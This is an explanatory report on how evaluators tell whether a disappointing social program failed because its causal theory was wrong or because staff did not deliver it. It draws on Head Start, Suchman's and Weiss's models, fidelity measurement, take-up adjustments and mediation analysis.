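# Theory failure and implementation failure: diagnosing a funded program that disappoints

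## What is the difference between theory failure and implementation failure?

Theory failure and implementation failure are two explanations for why a funded program missed its goal. In a theory failure, staff carried out the plan, but the plan rested on a false belief about what causes what. In an implementation failure, staff did not carry out the plan properly, so the disappointing result is poor evidence about the idea behind the plan. The American sociologist Edward Suchman drew a distinction of this kind in the late 1960s, when the US federal government was paying for large antipoverty programs and wanted to know whether they worked. The American evaluation researcher Carol Weiss developed it from 1972 on.

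The same two explanations are possible when research stalls. An alignment agenda, for instance, consists of a line of research meant to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend, and the reasons for thinking it will succeed. If the results do not come, those reasons may have been wrong, or the researchers may never have done the work those reasons required.

Head Start, the federal preschool program for poor children, is an early case in which people disagreed about whether the theory or the implementation had failed. The program cost about $300 million a year. Between June 1968 and May 1969, the Westinghouse Learning Corporation and Ohio University evaluated it for the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency behind the war on poverty. They sampled 104 centers and tested former Head Start children in first, second and third grade, along with matched children from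 the same schools who had not attended. *Readings in Evaluation Research* (Caro, 1971) reprinted their summary. Children from the summer programs did no better than the comparison group on almost every measure. Children from the full-year programs had a small advantage in readiness to learn at the start of first grade, but none in general school achievement a year later.

The evaluators listed several possible explanations. Poor homes might have undone an early gain, or the Head Start children might have helped everyone in their classrooms, including children in the comparison group. Head Start might also work well where centers ran it adequately, with poor implementation elsewhere hiding the effect. The rival explanation is that the idea was wrong, and that even a well-taught summer or year of preschool has no lasting effect on how poor children do at school.

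John Evans, whose office had designed the study, told its critics that its purpose was to assess the implementation of Head Start, not to test the idea. He used "implementation" to mean the national program as it actually operated, including both good and bad centers. That is a fair thing to assess, but it does not show whether the theory or the implementation failed. The evaluators tested children one to three years after they had left the program and never observed their classrooms, so they could not tell from the data whether a child who gained nothing had attended a well-run center or a chaotic one.

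To tell them apart, an evaluator needs the program theory, which is an account of how the program's activities should produce its intended outcome. Weiss's *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) lists fifteen assumptions in the theory of a job-training program for disadvantaged youth. Among them are that news of the training reaches the young people, they sign up and keep attending, the trainers teach well, the trainees absorb the lessons, jobs with adequate pay exist nearby, employers hire the trainees, and the trainees stay. Some of these assumptions are about what staff will do, and others are about how trainees and employers will respond. They all rest on the belief that these young people are out of work because they lack skills and work habits, not because the local economy has no entry-level jobs for them.

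A mediator is the intermediate change through which a program should produce its outcome. In the same example, it is the trainees' new skills and habits. Fidelity is how closely staff follow the program's design when they deliver it, for instance whether the trainers turned up and taught the planned course.

### Suchman's diagram

Suchman set out his model in a short 1969 article, also in Caro's collection. He observed that programs rarely act directly on their ultimate goal. Instead, they try to change an intermediate process that is expected to bring the goal about. His diagram therefore has two links, one from the activity to the "causal process" (later called a mediator) and one from that process to the desired effect.

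In the diagram, the first link runs from the activity to the causal process, and "program failure" means that the activity did not change the process. The second link runs from the causal process to the desired effect, and "theory failure" means that the process changed but the effect did not follow.

One of Suchman's examples is an obesity clinic. If an evaluation shows that people who attend the clinic do not lose weight, the clinic is a program failure. The theory fails if losing weight turns out not to reduce heart disease. His other example was Head Start. Even if preschool makes deprived children more curious, more curious children may not go on to have higher educational aspirations.

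Suchman divided the work of testing the diagram between evaluators, who test the first link, and basic researchers, who test the second. The clinic's evaluator weighs the patients and leaves the effect on heart disease to medical researchers. Suchman thought this was probably why so few evaluations could show a direct effect on ultimate objectives. The arrangement is convenient for evaluators but less so for a funder who supports the clinic to prevent heart attacks.

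The Westinghouse study offers a little evidence about which link in the Head Start chain broke. Evans held that the program had to change children's thinking and motivation to improve their chances in life, which makes those changes the mediator. Half of the first-graders from full-year programs had left Head Start only a summer earlier, and the other half had left more than a year earlier. If Head Start had produced a gain that later faded, the first half should have done better. Evans reported few significant differences and concluded that there had probably been little gain to begin with. The comparison is indirect, since nobody had tested the children as they left preschool. If Evans was right, the break is at the first link in Suchman's diagram, between the program and the mediator, and the label is program failure. That label doesn't distinguish a center that never taught its lessons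 from one that taught them all to no effect.

### Weiss and the mechanism

Weiss asked for much more detail in the middle of the chain. Her 1972 textbook *Evaluation Research* contained a diagram of a program in which teachers visit pupils' homes to improve their reading. She reproduced it in a 1997 chapter, which Rogers (2007) introduced to new readers in *Theory-Based Evaluation*. The visits lead parents and teachers to share their views, and from there the diagram branches. Teachers may come to understand the home culture, feel more sympathy for the children and teach in terms the children find comfortable. Parents may learn what the school expects and help more with homework, or make sure the child attends. The visits may also reveal a health or emotional problem that holds the child back, so that the child gets special help.

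Each branch is a different theory of why home visits would improve reading, and Weiss urged evaluators to collect data on the links in all of them. If reading scores stay flat, those data might show that parents did learn what the school expected but that homework went on as before. An evaluator who knows only that the visits took place can report only that they did not work.

In the 1997 chapter, Weiss separated two kinds of theory that evaluators had not been distinguishing. Implementation theory concerns how staff carry out the program, on the assumption that the results will follow if they do so as planned, with enough quality and intensity. Programmatic theory concerns the mechanism, meaning the response in participants that produces the result. Her example is contraceptive counseling. If pregnancies fall among women who receive it, the counseling is the activity, and the mechanism might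 be what the women learned. It might also be greater confidence, a shift in power between them and their partners, or a taboo against family planning that weakened because a counseling service existed. A clinic that wants to copy the program needs to know which mechanism was responsible, because a leaflet could supply the knowledge but probably not the confidence.

Weiss found that many evaluations described as theory-based covered only the first kind. One evaluated CATCH, a school program to lower children's risk of heart disease by improving their diet. The evaluators recorded how much of the course teachers completed and how much they changed the activities, and related both to what the children knew about food and intended to eat. Weiss thought this was an excellent use of data on delivery. But the program was supposed to work by changing psychosocial factors, and the published evaluation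 did not examine whether it had changed them. If the results had been disappointing, these data could have shown whether teachers gave the lessons, but would have done little to show which belief about children was false.

The confusion was common enough that Weiss (1997), in *How Can Theory-Based Evaluation Make Greater Headway?*, listed it among the problems with theory-based evaluation. It persisted, and ten years later Rogers found many organizations still working from a row of about five boxes, running from inputs through activities to impacts, with unlabeled arrows between them. An evaluator can use such a diagram to check delivery, but it doesn't state the causal assumptions that the arrows represent.

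### Two places to draw the line

Suchman and Weiss draw the line between theory failure and implementation failure in different places, though readers usually meet it as a single distinction that passed from Suchman to Weiss. Weiss's 1997 chapter credits Suchman with separating the failure to put the intended activities into operation, which she calls implementation failure, from the failure of those activities to bring about the desired effects, which she calls theory failure. Her line falls between the plan and its delivery, while the line in Suchman's diagram falls further along, at the mediator.

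The difference often does not matter, but it does when staff deliver a program exactly as planned and the mediator does not change. For example, every teacher might visit every home on the list, yet teachers and parents might understand each other no better than before.

| What happened | Suchman's 1969 diagram | Weiss's 1997 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Staff did not deliver the activities, and the mediator did not change | Program failure | Implementation failure |
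| Staff delivered the activities as planned, and the mediator did not change | Program failure | Theory failure |
| Staff delivered the activities as planned, the mediator changed, and the outcome did not follow | Theory failure | Theory failure |

Weiss may not have misread Suchman. She was summarizing his 1967 book, *Evaluative Research*, and the diagram comes from his 1969 article. The article is also slightly inconsistent. Just before the diagram, Suchman writes that an unsuccessful program may have failed to "operationalize" its theory, or the theory may have been deficient, which is close to Weiss's version. He adds that staff can put a program into operation very successfully and still see no change, because the theory is incorrect or because the activities translate it poorly ("the operation was a success, but the patient died"). A few sentences later, he defines the first kind of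 failure more broadly, as the inability to influence the causal variable.

Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976), in *Evaluation Research*, reprinted the diagram and raised an early objection about this middle case. They argued that when a program has not changed the causal process as expected, the result is both a program failure and a reason to question the theory. They could cite Suchman's own book, which ties the success or failure of programs to the proof or disproof of the knowledge behind them.

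One of their cases shows how hard the middle row is to pin down. A Florida county set up a program to coordinate services for patients coming home from state mental hospitals, hoping they would adjust better. After two years, evaluators compared its patients with those of a similar county that had no coordinator. In the coordinated county, 71.9% of patients had received services from community agencies, against 91.7% in the other. Only 36.3% had first contacted a service within a month of leaving hospital, against 81.3%. More had also gone back to hospital (46.9% against 38.5%). The comparison cannot rule out other differences between the counties, but there is no sign here that coordination put patients in touch with services, let alone helped them adjust.

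Chatterjee and colleagues concluded that the idea itself had a limit, because setting up a mechanism for coordination does not guarantee that people who need a service will get it. Shortly afterward they suggested a different diagnosis, that the policy might not have been implemented in a way that provided all the support patients needed. To choose between the two, one would have to know whether the coordinators did what the plan required, and figures on patients do not measure that.

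Later writers have mostly followed Weiss. In *Purposeful Program Theory* (2011), Sue Funnell and Patricia Rogers describe implementation failure as "not done right" and theory failure as "done right but still did not work". The newsletter essay *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* gives the same version and attributes it to Suchman's 1967 book.

From here on, this report also uses the terms as Weiss does. Implementation failure means that staff did not deliver the planned activities, or delivered them too weakly or too badly to test the theory. Theory failure means that staff delivered the activities as planned but the outcome did not follow, because a causal assumption was false. A drawback of this usage is that theory failure covers two rather different mistakes: wrongly assuming that the activity changes the mediator (the action theory), and wrongly assuming that the mediator changes the outcome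 (the conceptual theory). A third possibility is evaluation failure, in which the program had an effect and the study missed it.

Some cases are hard to classify even when the definitions are fixed. Funnell and Rogers imagine a policy of giving people apples to improve their health. If the apples were too small or unripe, implementation was clearly at fault. They also count apples that were delivered but not eaten as a possible sign of poor implementation. On Weiss's account, however, what participants do with a service belongs to programmatic theory, so uneaten apples are evidence against the theory if the plan was only to hand out apples. If the plan was to get people to eat one a day, implementation was incomplete. The classification depends on what the program undertook to deliver, which is much easier to agree on before the results are in.

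The two diagnoses call for different next steps. If Head Start centers had taught badly, the sensible response was to try the same idea again with better-trained staff and closer supervision. If they had taught as intended and the children still gained nothing that lasted, better delivery would have produced the same result, and the idea had to change, perhaps by starting earlier in childhood or continuing into the primary grades. A funder who mistakes implementation failure for theory failure gives up on an idea that nobody has tried. The opposite mistake can go on for years, because there is nearly always some flaw in delivery left to fix. The Westinghouse evaluators did not have the data to tell which kind of failure had occurred. They recommended lengthening the summer programs and using some of the full-year centers to experiment with new methods.

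## At which points between activity and outcome can a program fail?

A program can fail at any step between what its staff do and the outcome they want. An evaluator who knows only what went in and what came out cannot tell which step failed. In *Method and Theory in Program Evaluation* (1990), Huey-Tsyh Chen listed possible reasons for finding no effect in such an evaluation: the theory may be wrong, the staff may not have put it into practice, the treatment may have been too weak, or the outcome measure may have been too crude to detect a change.

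Chen also coined the terms action theory, for the link from activity to mediator, and conceptual theory, for the link from mediator to outcome. A full chain adds delivery before these links and the evaluator's measurement after them.

### The chain, link by link

In 1988 Chen and colleagues evaluated an antismoking program built around a comic book for schoolchildren. For such a program to work as intended, the school must hand out the comic, the children must read it and take in the story, the story must change how they think about smoking, and that change must lead fewer of them to smoke. If just as many smoke afterward, any of those steps could have failed.

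The comics may never have left the school office, in which case the program has not been tested. The children may have received them, but on the last day of term and without the planned class discussion, so they got only part of the program. They may have received everything planned but not read the comic, which would count against the action theory. If they could retell the story and thought worse of cigarettes than before, yet smoked just as much, that would count against the conceptual theory. Children may smoke when their friends do, whatever they think of cigarettes. Finally, the comic may have worked, but the study may not have detected the effect. A survey one month later, of children too young to have started smoking, would find no difference however good the comic was.

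Two evaluators can draw different diagnoses from the same questionnaires if they treat different steps as the mediator. For example, children may know the story well but like cigarettes as much as ever. If the mediator is knowledge of the story, the conceptual theory has failed, but if it is the children's attitude to smoking, the action theory has failed.

Distributing materials also doesn't ensure that people read them. *Effects of a Comic Booklet Intervention Aimed at Preventing Second-Hand Smoke Exposure* (2023) reports a randomized trial in Indonesia that gave a booklet and a sticker to pregnant women and their male partners. At the first survey, only about 15% of the men had read the whole booklet, and about 26% had read part of it. Some men in the comparison group, who had never received the booklet, also said they had read it, probably because they confused it with other health materials.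 The trial still reported an improvement in the men's smoking behavior. If that effect is real, some of it may have come through the sticker or the women rather than the men's reading.

The table shows the evidence that each kind of failure tends to leave.

| Failure | Delivery | Mediator | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation failure: not delivered | Activities missing | No change | No change |
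| Implementation failure: too weak or too poor | Activities cut short, diluted or badly done | Little change, or change only where delivery was fuller | No clear change |
| Theory failure: action theory | As planned | No change | No change |
| Theory failure: conceptual theory | As planned | Changed as intended | No change, in a study able to find one |
| Evaluation failure | As planned | Usually changed | No clear change, in a study too small, too short or too insensitive to find one |

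Drug education shows how a program's conceptual theory can fail. Some courses teach adolescents how to refuse drugs, on the theory that those who can resist an offer will use fewer drugs. Donaldson, Graham and Hansen (1994), in *Testing the generalizability of intervening mechanism theories*, found that skill at resisting did not significantly predict later drug use. Adolescents' beliefs about how common and how acceptable drug use was did matter. Normative education, a different approach that tries to correct these beliefs, had its effect through them. The pattern was virtually the same for alcohol, cigarettes and marijuana, for both sexes, and in public and private schools. A refusal course could therefore teach its skill perfectly without changing drug use, and an evaluator who tested only the skill would call the course a success.

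The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse because in both the mediator changes and the outcome appears not to. A study can easily miss an effect on the outcome. If a program works entirely through one mediator, its effect on the outcome is roughly *a* × *b*, where *a* is the change the activity makes in the mediator and *b* is the change in the outcome for each unit of change in the mediator. Suppose the comic turns 10 of every 100 children against smoking, and 20% of those children would otherwise have smoked. The effect is 0.10 × 0.20, or two fewer smokers per 100 children.

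If 20% of the comparison group smoke, a trial with 200 children in each group has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so it has almost no chance of detecting a two-point difference. It would need about 6,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance. If the school gives the comic to only half the children, the effect falls to one percentage point, and the trial needs roughly four times as many children. Weak delivery is an implementation failure, but it can also cause an evaluation failure by making the effect too small for the trial to detect.

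### Type III error

In statistics, a Type I error means finding an effect that does not exist, and a Type II error means missing one that does. Evaluation failure is usually a Type II error. A Type III error, described in Douglas Dobson and Thomas Cook's 1980 article *Avoiding Type III Error in Program Evaluation*, means judging a program ineffective when nobody delivered it.

The usual remedies for the first two errors do not correct the third. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the effect of a program that was not delivered. Random assignment makes the groups comparable but does not ensure that staff turn up. Chen cited Dobson and Cook's work among the few studies that had compared the treatment people received with the treatment planned. The two did not match exactly, even when the study design was rigorous.

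Chen traced the oversight to the agricultural origins of experimental methods. A researcher testing a fertilizer can spread it on some plots and keep it off others, exactly as planned. Human services are harder to control. Organizations sometimes accept a grant without committing to the program, local politics can block it, and staff with discretion tend to run it according to their own views and interests.

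Finding poor delivery does not show that good delivery would have worked, because a program can be badly delivered and also based on a wrong theory. If staff held half the planned sessions, holding the rest might have changed the result or might have made no difference. *Program implementation and evaluation results* (Rezmovic, 1982) re-examines Type III error in a field experiment. A finding of Type III error removes the grounds for calling the program ineffective, but it is not evidence that the program is effective.

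The term "Type III error" has other meanings in other fields. Mitroff and Bonoma (1978), in *Psychological Assumptions, Experimentation, and Real World Problems*, defined the "error of the third kind" as the probability of conducting the wrong experiment when one should have conducted the right one. The statistician Allyn Kimball had earlier used the phrase for giving the right answer to the wrong problem. A flawless trial of job training in a town with no jobs might be an error of the third kind for Mitroff and Bonoma, because the town needed a trial of something else, but it is not a Type III error in Dobson and Cook's sense, because the trainees received the training.

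### Stame's and Rossi's lists

In *What Doesn't Work?* (2010), the Italian evaluation researcher Nicoletta Stame distinguished failures of theory, implementation and methodology. Methodology failure overlaps with evaluation failure. Unlike the two-way split between theory and implementation, her list usefully includes the evaluator as a possible source of the disappointment, but it does not separate a false action theory from a false conceptual theory.

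The sociologist Peter Rossi is known for his "Iron Law" that the typical evaluation finds that a social program has little or no effect. In *The "Iron Law of Evaluation" Reconsidered*, Rossi (2003) softened the law but still held that programs fail because of a mistaken understanding of the social problem, an inappropriate intervention, or faulty implementation.

Two of Rossi's three sources of failure lie in the plan, and they match the two halves of a program theory, the conceptual theory and the action theory, fairly well. In Weiss's job-training example, the conceptual theory fails if planners misunderstand the problem, blaming unemployment on a lack of skills when there are no jobs nearby. If they are right about skills but choose lectures that teach none, the intervention is inappropriate and the action theory fails. Rossi thought design mistakes were common because program designers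 often lack training in social science and because the science itself offers weak guidance.

Much of Rossi's 2003 paper is about bad evaluation, though he doesn't list it as a source of program failure because it isn't the program's fault. A few elite organizations run large, generally good evaluations. Rossi believed that most evaluations come from local agencies, small firms and individual researchers, who often work with weak designs and too few participants because a funder has demanded "accountability". He had no firm count, but concluded that most evaluations claiming to measure a program's impact were not credible. That leaves the worth of many programs unknown, but doesn't show that they are worthless.

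*Flawed Social Experiments* makes a similar distinction. It counts far lower participation than expected as one way an experiment can fail, but does not count a finding of no impact. Low participation leaves the experiment with too little data. It can also reveal a problem with the program, because a voluntary service that cannot attract the people it is for has failed at an early link, whether or not it would have helped them.

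### When poor delivery counts against the theory

The second and third rows of the table are the hardest to distinguish. Either diagnosis is defensible for the Florida after-care program, where patients in the county with coordinated services received less service than patients in the comparison county.

Someone defending the idea would call this implementation failure, based on what reached the patients. Coordination should lead agencies to seek out people who have just left hospital, but agencies in the coordinated county initiated fewer contacts with patients than agencies in the other county. On that evidence, the county had coordination in name only, and nobody has tested whether real coordination helps.

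Members of 33 agencies and organizations helped develop the county's program, which ran for two years before the evaluation. Its stated hypothesis was that a program designed to coordinate services would help patients adjust better than a community with no designated coordinating service would. A critic would call the result a theory failure, specifically a failure of the action theory, because the county set up such a program and the patients got less help.

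The disagreement is about whether an agency's first call to a patient is part of the activity or a result of it. The coordinators did not deliver the program if the plan required them to ensure that the agency called. But if the plan was only to appoint coordinators, on the assumption that calls would follow, then that assumption was wrong.

Chatterjee and colleagues also answered people who blame implementation with a general argument from repeated failure. Community development corporations offered poor city neighborhoods seed money, management and technical skill, in the belief that economic growth would follow. Practically all of the corporations failed to produce that growth, and Chatterjee and colleagues thought inadequate programming alone was unlikely to explain such a uniform record. The argument works well against delivery problems that should vary from place to place, such as an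 incompetent director, but it is weaker against a fault that every site shares. If all the corporations had too little seed money, they could all fail, and their failures would be little evidence of what adequate funding would do.

A delinquency program in the same article shows how much one missing measurement can leave unanswered. About 150 young people in an eastern city received job training and counseling, and 75 others formed a comparison group. The theory was that young people turn to crime when they lack legitimate opportunities. After a year, the program group felt less alienated, but their antisocial attitudes had not changed. Their delinquent acts had increased "manifold", while the comparison group's had stayed about the same.

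Chatterjee and colleagues took this as a possible sign against the opportunity theory, but admitted that their design might be at fault. They do not report how many trainees found work, although access to work was the main thing the program had to change. If few did, the program hardly tested the theory. The outcome measure was involvement with the police, which can also rise when police watch a group more closely. Such a strange result could reflect a failure at almost any link.

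### A theory that needs conditions no agency can provide

Some theories hold only when researchers put them into practice themselves. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a study by Ann Davis, Simon Dinitz and Benjamin Pasamanick of whether people with schizophrenia could live at home instead of in hospital. The researchers randomly assigned newly hospitalized patients, 40% to home care with medication, 30% to home care with a placebo, and 30% to ordinary hospital treatment. A public health nurse visited each home-care patient weekly for the first three months and less often after that.

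After two and a half years, 77% of the home-care patients on medication had remained in the community, compared with 34% of those on placebos. The home-care patients functioned at least as well as the hospital group. Then the special nursing ended and the patients had to rely on ordinary outpatient clinics. Five years later, the groups no longer differed significantly in how many patients had returned to hospital, and the medicated group's advantage in functioning had eroded.

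The causal claim held up fairly well in this study, at least while the nurses kept visiting. Davis and colleagues blamed the follow-up results on the clinics, which assumed that patients were rational, responsible and interested in getting better, and so waited for them to come in. On that view, the failure was one of implementation, because the patients were no longer getting the treatment that had worked.

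But a public program also assumes that some agency will supply the treatment year after year. If no agency has the nurses or the money, calling each disappointing site an implementation failure shifts blame away from a plan that nobody can carry out. The program theory then contains a false assumption, even though its claim about what helps patients may be true. Chatterjee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they called for a major restructuring of mental health services because making clinics available was not enough.

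If some ordinary agencies deliver a program and others do not, the problem at the others can reasonably be described as implementation failure, and comparing them with the successful agencies shows what they lack. If no agency delivers it outside a research project, the program theory needs a cheaper or simpler activity, or a realistic account of who will pay for the original one. Even then, the failure to deliver nurses' visits would not show that the visits do not help.

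### Programs that work for the wrong reason

A good outcome does not prove that a program's theory is correct. In *The Essence of Program Theory*, Funnell and Rogers return to the imaginary policy of giving people apples. Suppose the theory is that apples improve health by raising vitamin C levels. People receive the apples, eat them and become healthier, but their vitamin C levels do not rise. Funnell and Rogers class this as theory failure with a "different causal path", even though the program met its goal.

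The difference matters when someone wants to adapt the program. The apples may have replaced potato chips and doughnuts, in which case another low-calorie snack would work as well and a vitamin tablet would do nothing. Or the benefit may come from quercetin, a chemical in apple skin, in which case red onions might be a good substitute. A funder who accepts the vitamin explanation because the program succeeded could pay for tablets and not understand why the second program fails.

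A theory can also be right for some people and wrong for others. Apples might help people whose illnesses come from poor nutrition and do little for people with infections. The average effect across both groups could then look weak or absent, and it would be better to direct the apples to the first group.

Program theories usually turn out to be wrong somewhere. Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, reviewed six published evaluations that had tested the theory behind a program. None of the original theories was completely right. Some of the evaluations also identified components that the program did not need. Six studies are too few for a general rate, but they suggest that an error in the theory is a poor reason by itself to end a program, because the outcome may not depend on the part that is wrong.

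## What must be measured to tell the two failures apart?

To tell the two failures apart, an evaluator has to record what staff delivered and how well, who took it up, what the control group received instead, whether the mediator changed, and whether the outcome did.

*Intervention Fidelity*, a short guide from the education research group Motivate Lab, describes an attempt by researchers to get more high school students to enroll in math and science courses by working through their parents. The plan was for parents to receive a brochure, visit a companion website, and talk with their children about how useful the subjects could be. The researchers expected parents to value the subjects more, families to talk about them more, and students to take more of the courses in 11th and 12th grade.

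### Delivery, dose and quality

Delivery is the easiest of these to measure, by checking whether the brochure arrived and the website worked. Dose is the amount each family received. Quality takes more effort to measure, because someone has to read the brochure or watch the session and judge it against a standard. A count of brochures mailed would not reveal two of Motivate Lab's examples of what might go wrong, a brochure that lacks specific information and a broken link to the website.

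Researchers often divide fidelity into five dimensions: adherence to the design, exposure (the dose), quality, participants' responsiveness, and differentiation from other programs. The University of North Carolina traces this division to a 1998 article by Dane and Schneider. Responsiveness complicates diagnosis because bored participants, like the uneaten apples described earlier, may be a sign that the idea is wrong. An evaluator who averages all five dimensions could give a well-delivered but boring program a low fidelity score, and so report a theory failure as an implementation failure.

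A fidelity score also means little without a stated theory of which components matter. Suppose the brochures arrived but the website never worked, so the program scores one component out of two. If parents only need to learn why science is useful, the brochure may be enough and the broken website a minor lapse. If they mainly need advice on how to raise the subject with a teenager, and that advice was on the website, they never received the program.

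The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, describes a program in which nurses visit families at home. In one randomized trial, paraprofessionals made the visits instead, and the program was only marginally effective even though every other detail was the same. A checklist that counted visits would not have shown the difference between the two versions.

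Evaluators should therefore name the essential components before they see the results. Nelson, Cordray and colleagues set out a five-step procedure for measuring fidelity in randomized trials, which starts from a model of how the program should work. A guide from NCEE (2023), the US government's center for education evaluation, includes a template for the task. *Fidelity, not adaptation, is essential for implementation* (2025) argued that the original research on a program should establish its essential components, and that later users should deliver them rather than adapt the program to the staff they have. That is sensible where the research exists, but otherwise staff who follow the manual closely are following the designer's guess about which components are essential.

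Fidelity is easy to measure in some programs. The Carnegie Foundation's *Fidelity of Implementation* gives the example of online exercises that teach students that they can improve with effort and good strategies. The software delivers the same content to everyone and records how far each student gets. For most other programs, fidelity data are patchy. *Fidelity of Intervention Delivery in Psychosocial and Behavioural Programs (FIPP)* (2025), a reporting guideline, notes that researchers often overlook fidelity, measure it inconsistently or underreport it.

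### Take-up

Take-up is the share of people offered a program who use it. A randomized trial normally compares everyone offered the program, including those who ignored the offer, with everyone in the control group. That keeps the comparison fair, because chance alone decided who got the offer. But the result is the average effect of the offer, which may be much smaller than the effect on those who accepted it.

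If the offer affects only the people who take it up, a simple formula recovers the second effect:

effect on those who took it up = average effect of the offer ÷ (take-up in the offered group − take-up in the control group)

Suppose a trial finds that offering tutoring raised test scores by 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are). If 25% of the students offered tutoring used it, and nobody in the control group did, the average effect on those who used it was 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.20, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. We divide by 0.25 because, out of every 100 students offered tutoring, 25 gained 0.20 on average and 75 gained nothing. If 10% of the control group had found the same tutoring elsewhere, the difference in take-up would be 15 percentage points and the implied effect would be 0.05 ÷ 0.15 = 0.33.

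The condition about the offer is easy to violate. For example, students who never came to tutoring might still have used the free workbook that came with the invitation and gained 0.02 each. Those 75 students would account for 0.015 of the average effect. The remaining 0.035 would come from the 25 who attended, so their true gain would be 0.14, but the formula would still give 0.20. The same problem arises when an evaluator counts people who attended a few sessions as non-participants. The formula also assumes that the offer did not discourage anyone from getting tutoring they would otherwise have had.

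An effect of 0.20 among users would suggest that the problem was recruitment rather than the tutoring. It would not show that the other 75% would gain as much if they came, because the students who accepted may have been those with the most to gain. The formula also doesn't make an imprecise result more conclusive, because it increases the margin of error in proportion to the effect. An estimate of 0.05 give or take 0.10 becomes 0.20 give or take 0.40.

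### What the control group received

Even when a program is delivered well, the control group in a trial may receive much of the same thing. If program schools use 80% of a set of teaching practices and control schools already use 60% of them, the trial tests only the difference of 20 percentage points. Evaluators call this difference the treatment contrast, and training slides from the STEPP Center at Northwestern University also call it "achieved relative strength".

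To measure the contrast between the program and comparison groups, observers have to score both on the same scale. *A structured five-step collaborative inquiry approach to mathematical reasoning in elementary school* used ten indicators, each scored from 0 to 3. The program class averaged 1.10 and the comparison class 0.48, a difference of about a fifth of the scale. The difference was largest in the step where students make a conjecture and plan how to test it (1.1 against 0.0). These figures are rough, since they come from one lesson per class per week for five weeks, but they show what the program added much better than the program class's score alone would.

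Sometimes a trial itself reduces the difference in services between the treatment and control groups. Jacob, Doolittle and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Learning From Null Results*, describe an evaluation of Reading Partners, which provides volunteer tutors for struggling readers. Students in the control group were more likely than tutored students to get help in small groups, apparently because schools redirected their other resources to the children without a tutor. Overall, 65% of the control group received some extra reading instruction. Even if the tutors had done everything right, the trial would have found only a modest difference.

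A program may do what its designers expected and still show little advantage because the alternative does the same. This weak contrast is neither a theory failure nor an implementation failure. A school may reasonably decide not to buy the program, but the result is a poor reason to reject the idea behind it.

Chris Hulleman and David Cordray's *Moving from the Lab to the Field* (2009) examined how the contrast between treatment and control groups changed when an exercise moved from a laboratory to classrooms. Students in the treatment group wrote about how the material they were learning related to their own lives, while the control group did a different writing task. The exercise increased how useful students thought the material was by 0.45 standard deviations among college students in the laboratory, but by only 0.05 in high school science classes. The contrast between the groups was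 also weaker in the classrooms, which suggests that delivery partly explains the smaller effect.

It is harder to know how much of the drop the weaker contrast explains. If the effect is proportional to the contrast, the contrast would have to have shrunk to about a ninth of its laboratory size to explain the whole drop. The participants also differed in age and in what they were studying, and nobody assigned the strength of the contrast at random.

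### Comparing well-run and badly run sites

Evaluators with fidelity data can compare sites that ran the program well with sites that ran it badly. Better results at the well-run sites suggest, but do not prove, that the theory is sound and that the other sites have an implementation problem. In Education Week (2021), Heather Hill described a review of 72 studies of school programs, which found that evaluations showed few positive effects where schools did not adopt or maintain the program's elements.

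Sites that deliver a program well also differ from other sites in other ways. A school with stable staff and an experienced principal may deliver a program well, and might have had better results without it. In the Dutch study *What Is Needed to Create a Prosocial Classroom?*, children in classes that delivered the program with high fidelity scored higher on cooperation than children in low-fidelity classes, but nearly all of that gap was already there at the first measurement. The averages were 4.08 and 3.88 at the first measurement, and 4.05 and 3.83 at the last. Comparing only the final averages would make the gap look like a benefit of better delivery.

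A link between dose and outcomes can also mislead. *Fidelity of Implementation of an Evidence-Based HIV Prevention Program* found that students in the Bahamas whose teachers taught fewer than five core activities showed no measurable gain in HIV knowledge. Those whose teachers taught fewer than nine did not become more likely to intend to use protection. Students may need that many activities, but a teacher who skips activities may also teach the remaining ones badly, or work in a school where lessons are often canceled.

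In a Ugandan evaluation of the sex education program *The World Starts With Me*, the researchers left three schools that had taught only the first seven of 14 lessons out of the main analysis. In a separate analysis that included such schools, they found none of the program's benefits in schools that had taught less than half the lessons, and two results there were worse than in the comparison schools. The poorer results may be due to the missed lessons or to whatever kept those schools from finishing. Leaving these schools out also meant that the main analysis measured the program's effect in schools able to teach most of it, rather than the effect of giving schools the program.

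*Linking Fidelity of Implementation to Outcomes in Real-World Settings*, by the US research organization MDRC, reports a relationship between fidelity and children's outcomes in Boston's public preschools, but warns that it is only an association. The district decided to improve fidelity at its weaker schools anyway. That may well be a reasonable decision for a district already committed to the program, but the association is weak evidence for a funder deciding whether the theory is right.

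Evaluators can do better by sorting sites according to something they knew beforehand, then comparing program and control schools within each group. Jacob and colleagues cite an evaluation of ANet, a program that helps schools use data in teaching, which divided matched pairs of schools into three groups by how ready program staff judged the schools to be. The overall result was null, but achievement rose in the readiest schools and fell in the least ready. Differences between ready and unready schools cannot create those effects on their own, because each group had its own control schools. Something else about the ready schools, such as better-prepared students, could still have made the program work there. The cleanest way to find out whether a component matters is to vary the component itself, as the home-visiting trial did.

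### The mediator

Random assignment protects the estimate of a program's effect on the mediator just as it protects the estimate of its effect on the outcome, so the mediator is one of the most useful things to measure. *Experimental education research*, by Sims, Anders and colleagues, discusses Helping Handwriting Shine, an English program in which pupils practiced fine motor control for eight weeks. The theory was that faster, more automatic handwriting would free their attention for what they were writing. Two experiments found no clear effect on writing skills (estimates of −0.02 and 0.12 standard deviations) or on writing speed. If the practice sessions took place as planned, the action theory is what most likely failed. The experiments did not test whether faster handwriting helps children write better, because the program did not clearly make their handwriting faster.

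When the mediator does change, many evaluators try to estimate how much of the program's effect passed through it. The usual method, mediation analysis, estimates *a* and *b* from the comic-book example and multiplies them. Random assignment protects the estimate of *a*, the effect on the mediator, from confounding. But *b* comes from comparing people in the same group whose levels of the mediator were not randomly assigned, so those with more of it may also differ in other ways.

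The brochure program shows how this can go wrong. Suppose parents' opinions of science don't affect which courses their children choose, but children who already like science take more of it and have parents who are easier to persuade. Parents who value science more will then have children who take more of it, so the analysis will wrongly attribute the enrollment to the parents' opinions and appear to confirm a false conceptual theory.

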